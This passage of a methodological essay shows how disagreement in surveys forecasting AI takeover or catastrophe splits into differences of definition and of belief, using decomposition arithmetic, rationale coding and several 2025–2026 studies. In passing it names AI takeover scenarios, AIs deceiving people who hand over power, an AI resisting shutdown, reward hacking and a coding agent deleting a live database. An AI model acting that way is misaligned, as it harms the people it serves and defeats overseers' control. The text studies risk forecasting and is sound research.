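| With willing handover | 25% | 32% |

The 17-point gap from the top left cell to the bottom right one can be broken down in two ways. If the definition changes first, the wider definition adds 10 points, and switching from Forecaster 1's beliefs to Forecaster 2's adds another 7. If the beliefs change first, the forecast falls by 3 points, and the wider definition then adds 20. So the definition accounts for either 10 or 20 points, depending on whose beliefs the organizer holds fixed. Neither order is more correct, and the usual solution is to average them, which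 attributes 15 points to the definition and 2 to beliefs. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed the same kind of averaging in 1955 for comparing rates, such as the death rates of two populations with different age structures.

There is a shortcut for longer lists. For each scenario that only one forecaster counts, the definition contributes the average of their two probabilities. For the handover, that is the average of 10% and 20%, or 15 points. For every scenario, beliefs contribute the difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by the fraction of the two forecasters who count it. This gives −1 for violent takeover, −2 for peaceful takeover, and 5 (half of 10) for the handover, a total of 2 points.

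The forecasters disagree more about the future than that total of 2 points suggests. They differ by 10 points on the handover, and smaller differences in the other direction partly cancel this out. Under the narrower definition, their order reverses, with Forecaster 1 at 15% and Forecaster 2 at 12%. Someone choosing an adviser on hostile AI systems would therefore rank the two differently depending on whether they used the headline forecasts or the forecasters' beliefs about hostile AI systems. An organizer should publish each scenario's contribution along with the totals.

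Rosenberg and colleagues collected about half of what this calculation needs. Their survey gave participants mutually exclusive outcomes, so a reader can add up each group's medians under several definitions. If only extinction counts, the concerned group's medians for the different causes add up to 15.5% by 2100 and the skeptics' to 0.06%, a ratio of roughly 260. Including a halving of the population gives 20.5% and about 1.1%, a ratio of 19. Including widespread misery as well gives 23.5% and 7.6%, a ratio of about 3.

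These sums are rough. The median concerned participant gave 35% when asked directly about the whole set, compared with a sum of 23.5%. More importantly, the researchers had supplied a definition of catastrophe, so they didn't ask participants which of the outcomes they would call one themselves. Without those answers, which one extra column of checkboxes would have collected, we can't calculate how much of the spread comes from definitions.

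### From two forecasters to a panel

With a whole panel, the aim is to explain the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose two more people join the panel. Forecaster 3 expects a lot of trouble but counts only violent takeovers, while Forecaster 4 counts everything but expects very little trouble.

The organizer can calculate two extra numbers for each person. One applies the person's own definition to the panel's average beliefs. The other applies an average definition to the person's own beliefs, weighting each scenario by the share of the panel that counts it. Here all four panelists count violent takeover, three count peaceful takeover and two count the handover, so the weights are 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

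| Forecaster | Violent, peaceful, handover | Counts | Forecast | Own definition, average beliefs | Own beliefs, average definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5%, 10%, 10% | First two | 15% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 4%, 8%, 20% | All three | 32% | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 8%, 12%, 5% | Violent only | 8% | 4.5% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 1%, 2%, 3% | All three | 6% | 22% | 4% |

The last column shows that Forecaster 3 is nearly as pessimistic as Forecaster 2, and gives a bad outcome about five times the probability that Forecaster 4 does. A narrow definition hid the difference between Forecasters 3 and 4, who would otherwise appear to agree, at 8% and 6%.

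The organizer calculates each factor's share of the spread by dividing the covariance between that factor's column and the actual forecasts by the variance of the forecasts. Covariance measures how much two sets of numbers rise and fall together. In this panel, definitions account for 31% of the variance and beliefs for 36%. The remaining 33% comes from how the two combine. For example, Forecaster 2 counts the handover and also considers it much more likely than anyone else does, and either alone would have raised her forecast less. With only two forecasters, this remainder is always zero, and the method gives the same 15 and 2 points as before. For a larger panel, reporting the remainder separately is more honest than dividing it between the other two.

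The same panel also shows that when forecasters are asked again under one definition, the result depends on which definition is chosen. If everyone counted all three scenarios, the variance would fall by only 11%. If everyone counted the first two, it would fall by 63%, and if everyone counted only violent takeovers, it would fall by 94%. Much of the 94% drop occurs because violent takeovers are unlikely, so all the forecasts fall between 1% and 8%. The highest forecast is then eight times the lowest, up from about five times, so the disagreement grows in ratio terms. An organizer who wants to show that definitions explain most of the disagreement can nearly always find a definition that does so.

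Small panels also make the shares less reliable, because one unusual person can change them a great deal. The organizer can check this by repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the actual one, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculating the shares each time. Rosenberg and colleagues used this method to test their ranking of near-term questions and found that much of the skeptics' ranking was noise. With 11 people in each group, definitions might explain anything from almost none to most of the spread, even if the estimate is 40%.

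### When forecasters don't follow the definition

All of these methods assume that people use the definition they receive or the one they report. They may skim it, forget it partway through, or find that it doesn't settle the case they have in mind. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study could not tell whether one of the study's criteria required an AI system to infiltrate secured private computing clusters or only to start new copies of itself whenever someone switched one off. The commenter thought infiltration was much harder. Two forecasters who read the criterion differently would be forecasting different events, even if both had received the same definition.

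Rosenberg and colleagues describe a subtler case. Suppose participants are asked how much more worried they would be if an AI resisted being shut down. A worried participant may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while an unworried one pictures something harmless that meets the criteria only technically. They will give very different answers, although they might react identically to any particular event. The question covers both kinds of event, and each person thinks of the kind they expect. The researchers think better criteria would reduce this problem but not remove it.

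A few vignettes placed after the definition can show whether people are applying it. Publishing the results both with and without the people who misclassify the vignettes is safer than just dropping them, because careful readers may also differ from the rest in their beliefs about AI.

Answers also change for reasons unrelated to definitions. In the 2023 study, participants spent about ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters of increasing size, and later about an hour on a longer version. In the first round, such disasters were among the events that would have alarmed the concerned group most. By the second, the median concerned participant said the disasters would lower the risk of existential catastrophe, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. If an organizer had changed a definition between the two rounds, it would have been easy to attribute the reversal to the new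 definition, so a survey that asks twice needs a control group.

### When the examples affect the answers

Vignettes and scenarios can create the opinions they are supposed to measure. A forecaster who had never thought about coups may start counting them once she sees one on a list. Spelling out scenarios may also make them seem more likely, as support theory predicts. Even considering one related event can change an estimate. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of an expert who moves from 10% to 13% after thinking through what a related event would imply.

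The order of the survey can limit how much one question influences the answer to another. Forecasters should first answer the question in its ordinary wording, then give the scenario probabilities, and only then say which scenarios count. A randomly chosen half could skip the scenarios and make a second forecast right after the first, which would show whether seeing the list raised the answers.

The organizer can also check the calculation against the first forecast. If Forecaster 1 originally answered 18%, but the scenarios he counts add up to 15%, the list leaves 3 points unaccounted for. He may have had another scenario in mind, or he may not have added up the probabilities. The organizer should report this difference as unexplained. Rosenberg and colleagues ran a related check on their conditional forecasts and asked participants to revise any that contradicted each other. They ended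 up discarding 13 of 647 sets (2%), which suggests that careful forecasters can handle this kind of arithmetic.

Whoever writes the scenarios also decides which distinctions people can express. The Metaculus employee argues that people often disagree because they think in different basic concepts, or "primitives". One person may base several forecasts on how competent institutions are in general, while another judges the government's effectiveness in each crisis separately. A list built around violence may suit a forecaster who worries about robot armies but make little sense to one who mainly cares whether people consented. The proposed remedy is for each side to write its own tree of questions and then forecast on the other's. For a takeover survey, this would mean running the calculation on two lists. If the definition explains 15 points on one and 4 on the other, the estimate depends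 heavily on the list.

### When a definition contains a belief

The hardest objection is that a difference in definitions may come from a difference in beliefs. Forecaster 1 doesn't count a willing handover as a takeover, and Forecaster 2 does. The calculation treats this as a difference in how they use a word. But Forecaster 2 may count it because she expects the AIs to deceive the people who hand over power, and expects those people to regret it when they find out. Forecaster 1 may exclude it because he expects the AIs to keep their promises.

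In that case they could have the same definition. Both might count any transfer of power that people opposed at the time or would later regret. The organizer can check this by splitting the handover into two scenarios, one that people would regret and one that they wouldn't. Suppose Forecaster 1 puts all of his 10% on the handover without regret, and Forecaster 2 puts all of her 20% on the handover with regret. Both now count the same three scenarios, and their forecasts are still 15% and 32%. The entire 17-point gap now counts as a difference in beliefs, although neither forecaster has changed their mind.

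The estimate of definitional spread therefore depends on how finely the scenarios divide the future. A coarse list can make a disagreement about consequences look like one about words. Splitting every scenario isn't practical, since each split adds questions and makes people estimate smaller probabilities. The organizer can focus on the scenarios that contribute most to the definitional part. Here that is only the handover, so the organizer can ask the people who count it whether they would still count it if it went well. Those who say yes differ from the others in their definition, or perhaps in their values. Those who say no are forecasting what happens after the handover, and the organizer should ask them how likely they think that outcome is.

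## Finding differences of definition in forecasters' written reasons

Few surveys ask forecasters which scenarios they count, so an analyst usually has to look for differences of definition after the survey has closed. The best place to look is in the rationales, the written reasons forecasters give with their numbers. Some forecasters state which events their number refers to, others only hint at it, and many don't mention it.

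### Coding a rationale

To compare more than a handful of rationales, the analyst has to code them, which means sorting them into categories by fixed rules. The rules start from a list of the choices on which definitions could differ. For a question about misaligned AI, the list might be:

- whose intentions count, such as the developer's, the user's or the public's
- whether harm counts if people deliberately misused an obedient system
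- whether the outcome counts if people survive it
- whether it counts if people willingly make AI systems their successors

The analyst should write this list before seeing any rationales next to their forecasts. Otherwise the analyst can easily settle on whichever distinction happens to separate high forecasts from low ones.

For each choice, a coder marks the rationale as "counts", "doesn't count", "unclear" or "silent", based only on statements about what belongs in the event. "AI systems will keep some people alive" is a prediction, while "my figure includes futures where AI systems keep some people alive" is a definition. Two coders work separately, without seeing the forecasts. Someone should also delete any numbers from the text, because a coder who knows that the writer said 90% may read a vague sentence as a broad definition.

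The coders then report how often they agreed, corrected for chance. The usual statistic for two coders is Cohen's kappa, which has the same weakness as Fleiss's kappa when nearly all the answers are alike. Suppose two coders read 100 rationales and agree that two of them exclude willing succession, and each coder marks one more that the other doesn't. They agree on 98% of the texts, and kappa is 0.66. If one coder removes one of the two shared marks, agreement falls only to 97%, but kappa drops to 0.39. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes the same problem in samples of 100 texts.

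The last step is to compare the forecasts of people who read the question differently. Coding errors shrink the apparent gap. If 90% of the people in each group were coded correctly, a true gap of 20 points will appear as 16. The gap may also reflect more than definitions, since people who exclude willing succession may be more hopeful about AI in general. Separating the effect of definitions from that of general optimism requires forecasters' probabilities for individual scenarios.

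### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of prominent people in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees before the event on the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The survey defined artificial general intelligence, but respondents evidently had to decide for themselves what "disempowerment" meant.

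The organizers published six comments on this question. The table codes them on two of the choices.

| Comment, in brief | AI successors that keep human values | People survive without control |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't disempowerment if human preferences keep a major influence, even without today's humans | Doesn't count | Silent |
| Extinction is below 10%, but permanent disempowerment is a significant possibility and may not be bad | Silent | Counts |
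| Humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive | Doesn't count | Counts only if the values are lost |
| Competition leads to superintelligence, and people are unlikely to keep control of it | Silent | Counts |
| Most of the risk is from events such as nuclear war, and disempowerment is hard to define | Silent | Unclear |
| Ceding control will probably go badly, whatever the alignment method | Silent | Unclear |

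The third commenter explicitly doesn't count it as disempowerment if people "deliberately empower a successor species" that shares many of their values, even if AIs make the decisions. The second commenter seems to treat loss of power as enough, because they describe a disempowerment that may leave the future perfectly good. For the first commenter, it isn't disempowerment if today's humans are gone but their preferences still shape the future, though it might still be extinction, which the question also covers. The last comment is mostly a prediction about what happens after people give up control, so readers can infer little from it about the writer's definition.

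These comments prove that attendees read the question differently, but we can't tell from them how much of the range from 5% to 95% this explains, because the organizers selected the comments and published them without the writers' forecasts. As a rough calculation, suppose half the attendees counted successors that keep human values, and that this added 10 points to each of their forecasts, whatever else they believed. The answers had a standard deviation of 24.2 points, so the definition would account for about 4% of the variance. An effect of 20 points would account for 17%, and one of 34 points for about half. For comparison, the attendees' expected dates for general AI account for about 6% (a correlation of −0.25).

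Even with all the forecasts and comments, the sample would be small. If the coders found ten people with each reading, the difference between the two groups' average forecasts would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the coders could reliably detect only a very large difference.

None of the six comments mentions whether "human disempowerment" also includes an important case, in which people use AI to take over permanently, for example by setting up an authoritarian state. Nearly everyone in such a state would be powerless, but the rulers would be human. In the same survey, 43 of the 59 attendees wanted the field to put more effort into scenarios of this kind.

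### Rationales in the tournament and LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a much larger written record. Its 169 participants wrote rationales for their forecasts and could win prizes for good rationales. Each team also summarized the main arguments for its members' forecasts, and the institute later combined these summaries into lists of arguments for higher and lower risk.

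The tournament had set numerical thresholds for deaths, so the summaries mostly show how forecasters applied a definition. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, and one team noted that uncontacted tribes alone are thought to number about ten thousand people. Another team argued that a catastrophe was unlikely because AIs interested in human affairs would probably want "to control and not destroy" people. This supports a low forecast of mass death but describes a takeover, so someone who saw only the forecast could easily mistake the team's view for confidence that people would stay in charge.

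The summaries also suggest differences over misuse and causation. Some teams included wars that start because armed forces rely on AI they don't understand, which a strict reading of "caused by AI" might exclude. But a team summary can't be matched to one person's forecast, and it may not represent the whole team. One participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Summaries can also contain mistakes. One team listed the possibility that an AI would cool the planet to suit its computers as a reason for a lower forecast of extinction, when it is a reason for a higher one.

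LEAP, the institute's expert panel, collects a plain-text rationale from each respondent for every question. Murphy and colleagues report that the first three waves produced 1.7 million words and that expert rationales averaged 92 words. Human judges and language models score the rationales, and the best ones win prizes. The resolution criteria are meant to leave little room for different interpretations, but the rationales could show where forecasters still interpret a question differently. The researchers attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty. Some of that disagreement may come from forecasters defining terms differently, but this calculation can't separate it from the rest.

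The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes LEAP rationales by comparing the arguments of people with high and low forecasts. In Wave 9, this revealed the dispute over whether AI is entangled with every route to catastrophe. Unlike a blind coder, however, whoever writes the summary knows which group each rationale came from and looks for arguments that separate the groups. The writer could therefore miss a disagreement about the word "directly" that existed within both groups.

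### Three rounds with 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to study 24 AI risks. Their 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The researchers aimed partly to reduce "artificial disagreement", including disagreement that arises when experts misunderstand definitions.

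The risk closest to misalignment was titled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Its description was broader and covered systems that act against ethical standards or human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users". It also mentioned causes such as reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. A system can act against ethical standards without having goals of its own, so some events fit the description but not the title.

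In their comments, some experts argued that AI has no true goals, and one attributed the harm to human values imprinted in the model. Another expert called this "the most inflexibly anthropomorphic interpretation" of agency. That expert counted any harmful action that humans did not intend as an AI pursuing a goal, such as a coding agent deleting part of a company's live database while working on a user's request. Two experts could therefore expect the same accidents and still rate this risk very differently.

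The feedback experts received between rounds may have made the difference harder to see. They could read the raw comments and an AI-generated summary of them, but the summary made a dispute about the word "goals" look like a dispute about probabilities. It described a disagreement between people who thought the risk was unlikely but possibly "rapidly catastrophic" and people who found it implausible with current architectures.

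Experts also had to decide where to put a misaligned system that builds a weapon, because another of the 24 risks, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", included mass harm from misaligned systems. They gave that risk a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards, compared with about 17% for misalignment. Because the categories overlap, readers can't simply add the two figures or treat the 17% as the whole risk from misaligned AI.

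The study's main results don't compare the spread between rounds, so the study doesn't establish whether seeing other people's reasons reduced it. Saeri and colleagues write that experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment. They say the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. The data are public, so another researcher could compare the first and last rounds for the people who completed both.

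Even a large reduction wouldn't prove that the original disagreement was about the definition. Experts may learn facts from each other or move towards the majority to avoid standing out, although anonymity should limit the second effect. The average can also change because some people leave, as 58 did here. An organizer could distinguish between some of these explanations by showing one random group only clarifications of the definition and another only the distribution of answers. If the first group converged just as much, misunderstanding would be a good explanation.

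The comments had a clearer effect on the results for AI welfare, the risk of mistreating AI systems that might be sentient. The scale had no category for harm to an AI, so experts had to adapt the one for human rights. Several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, and others disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it was unimportant.

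### Language models as coders

Language models can cheaply read thousands of rationales, which would take people a long time. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from IARPA's geopolitical forecasting tournament for 60 patterns of reasoning, at a cost of about $400. The pattern closest to definitional coding, "Resolution Criteria Deep Dive", doesn't identify which reading of the question a forecaster chose. The researchers also gave the model each forecast to check whether it matched the reasons, but a study of definitions should withhold the forecasts.

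When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales, it agreed with GPT-4o 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present, with a kappa of 0.56. Across six variations of the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same score as before in 82% to 95% of cases, but in only about 60% when it scored each pattern separately. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that including related patterns in the same prompt helps the model tell them apart, so an analyst coding definitions should probably put all the choices in one prompt too. Newer models may be more consistent.

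Two models can make the same mistake, so the rate at which they disagree doesn't measure how often they are wrong. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models coded students' written answers and assigned identical sets of codes to 58.9% of them. For the more common codes, the median kappa was 0.88. The researchers note that this agreement establishes reliability but not validity against human judgment.

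Human coders are an imperfect standard, though. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), people did better than models on difficult, abstract sentences and worse on simple ones, but agreement among them was only 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), mismatches between model and human codes rose modestly over the last fifth of the documents, possibly because the human coders had become tired or less consistent.

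The hardest step may be noticing that a rationale mentions a choice of definition. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and models coded written reasons for literary judgments. Both found it harder to identify which criteria a writer had used than to tell whether the writer had applied them favorably or unfavorably. By analogy, a coder may easily recognize a forecaster's statement that "a successor species that retains many of our values" doesn't count, but miss a passing remark that implies the same thing.

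None of these studies coded which events a forecaster counted, so an analyst has to measure the model's error rate on the survey's own rationales. Two trained people could code a few hundred of them without seeing the model's answers. The report should give the rates of missed and false marks for each choice, because a model that marks everything "silent" would be right most of the time. Having people check the model's codes is faster but a less reliable test. In *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), agreement rose sharply when researchers checked a model's codes instead of coding from scratch, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have been too willing to accept its choices. Where people and models disagree, an independent expert can compare their codes without knowing which are whose, as in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026).

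### Missing reasons and silence

Many forecasts have no rationale, or one too short to contain a definition. Rationales were optional in the IARPA tournament, and the median length in Karvetski and colleagues' sample was 35 words, even after they excluded those under ten words. Forecasters who explain their definition may also differ from those who don't. They may have thought longer about the question or have an unusual reading that they feel they need to defend.

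Forecasters may also come up with their reasons after choosing a number. Someone who put down 30% on instinct may decide what "disempowerment" means only while writing the explanation. Prizes for explanations don't necessarily prevent this, since a judge may prefer a persuasive argument about AI to a dull sentence about what the forecaster counted as disempowerment.

The most common problem, and the easiest to mishandle, is that a rationale doesn't say how the writer interprets a term. If a rationale doesn't mention successors, that doesn't show that the writer counts them. The writer may exclude them without saying so, perhaps because it seems too obvious to mention, or may never have considered the case. Two summit respondents (3%) wrote that they exclude successors that keep human values, but from the published comments alone, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to nearly everyone.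 The analyst can run the comparison twice, first coding every rationale that doesn't mention successors as including them, then as excluding them. If the conclusion changes, the rationales can't settle the question.

### Follow-up questions

When coding suggests a difference of definition, the organizer can contact the forecasters again. An open question should come first, such as "What kinds of future did you have in mind?", because a list of cases can put new ideas into people's heads. The organizer can then ask whether the original figure included particular cases. For the summit survey, these might be:

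- People deliberately choose AI successors that keep many human values.
- People live comfortably but can no longer overrule AI systems.
- A small group of people uses obedient AI to rule everyone else permanently.
- A nuclear war in which AI played no part ends in human extinction.

For each case, the forecaster should also give the forecast they would have made under the opposite reading. Suppose one attendee excluded chosen successors and answered 20%, while another included them and answered 50%. If the first would give 45% with successors included and the second would give 25% with them excluded, they differ by only 5 points under either reading, so the definition accounts for 25 of the original 30 points. If they would instead give 22% and 48%, the definition accounts for only 2 points. Comments alone may not distinguish these two situations, because the attendees could have written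 the same ones in both.

Organizers can find some of these differences before the survey opens by asking a few people to think aloud as they answer. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts and discovered that the survey's threshold for catastrophic financial loss was too low. The trial didn't prevent the confusion over AI welfare, so trials like this can't replace asking the actual respondents questions.

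The organizer should ask while forecasters still remember what they had in mind, and should contact a random sample as well as those with extreme forecasts. Respondents also need to be able to answer that they hadn't considered a case, because a forced yes or no would record a definition they didn't have when they made their forecast.
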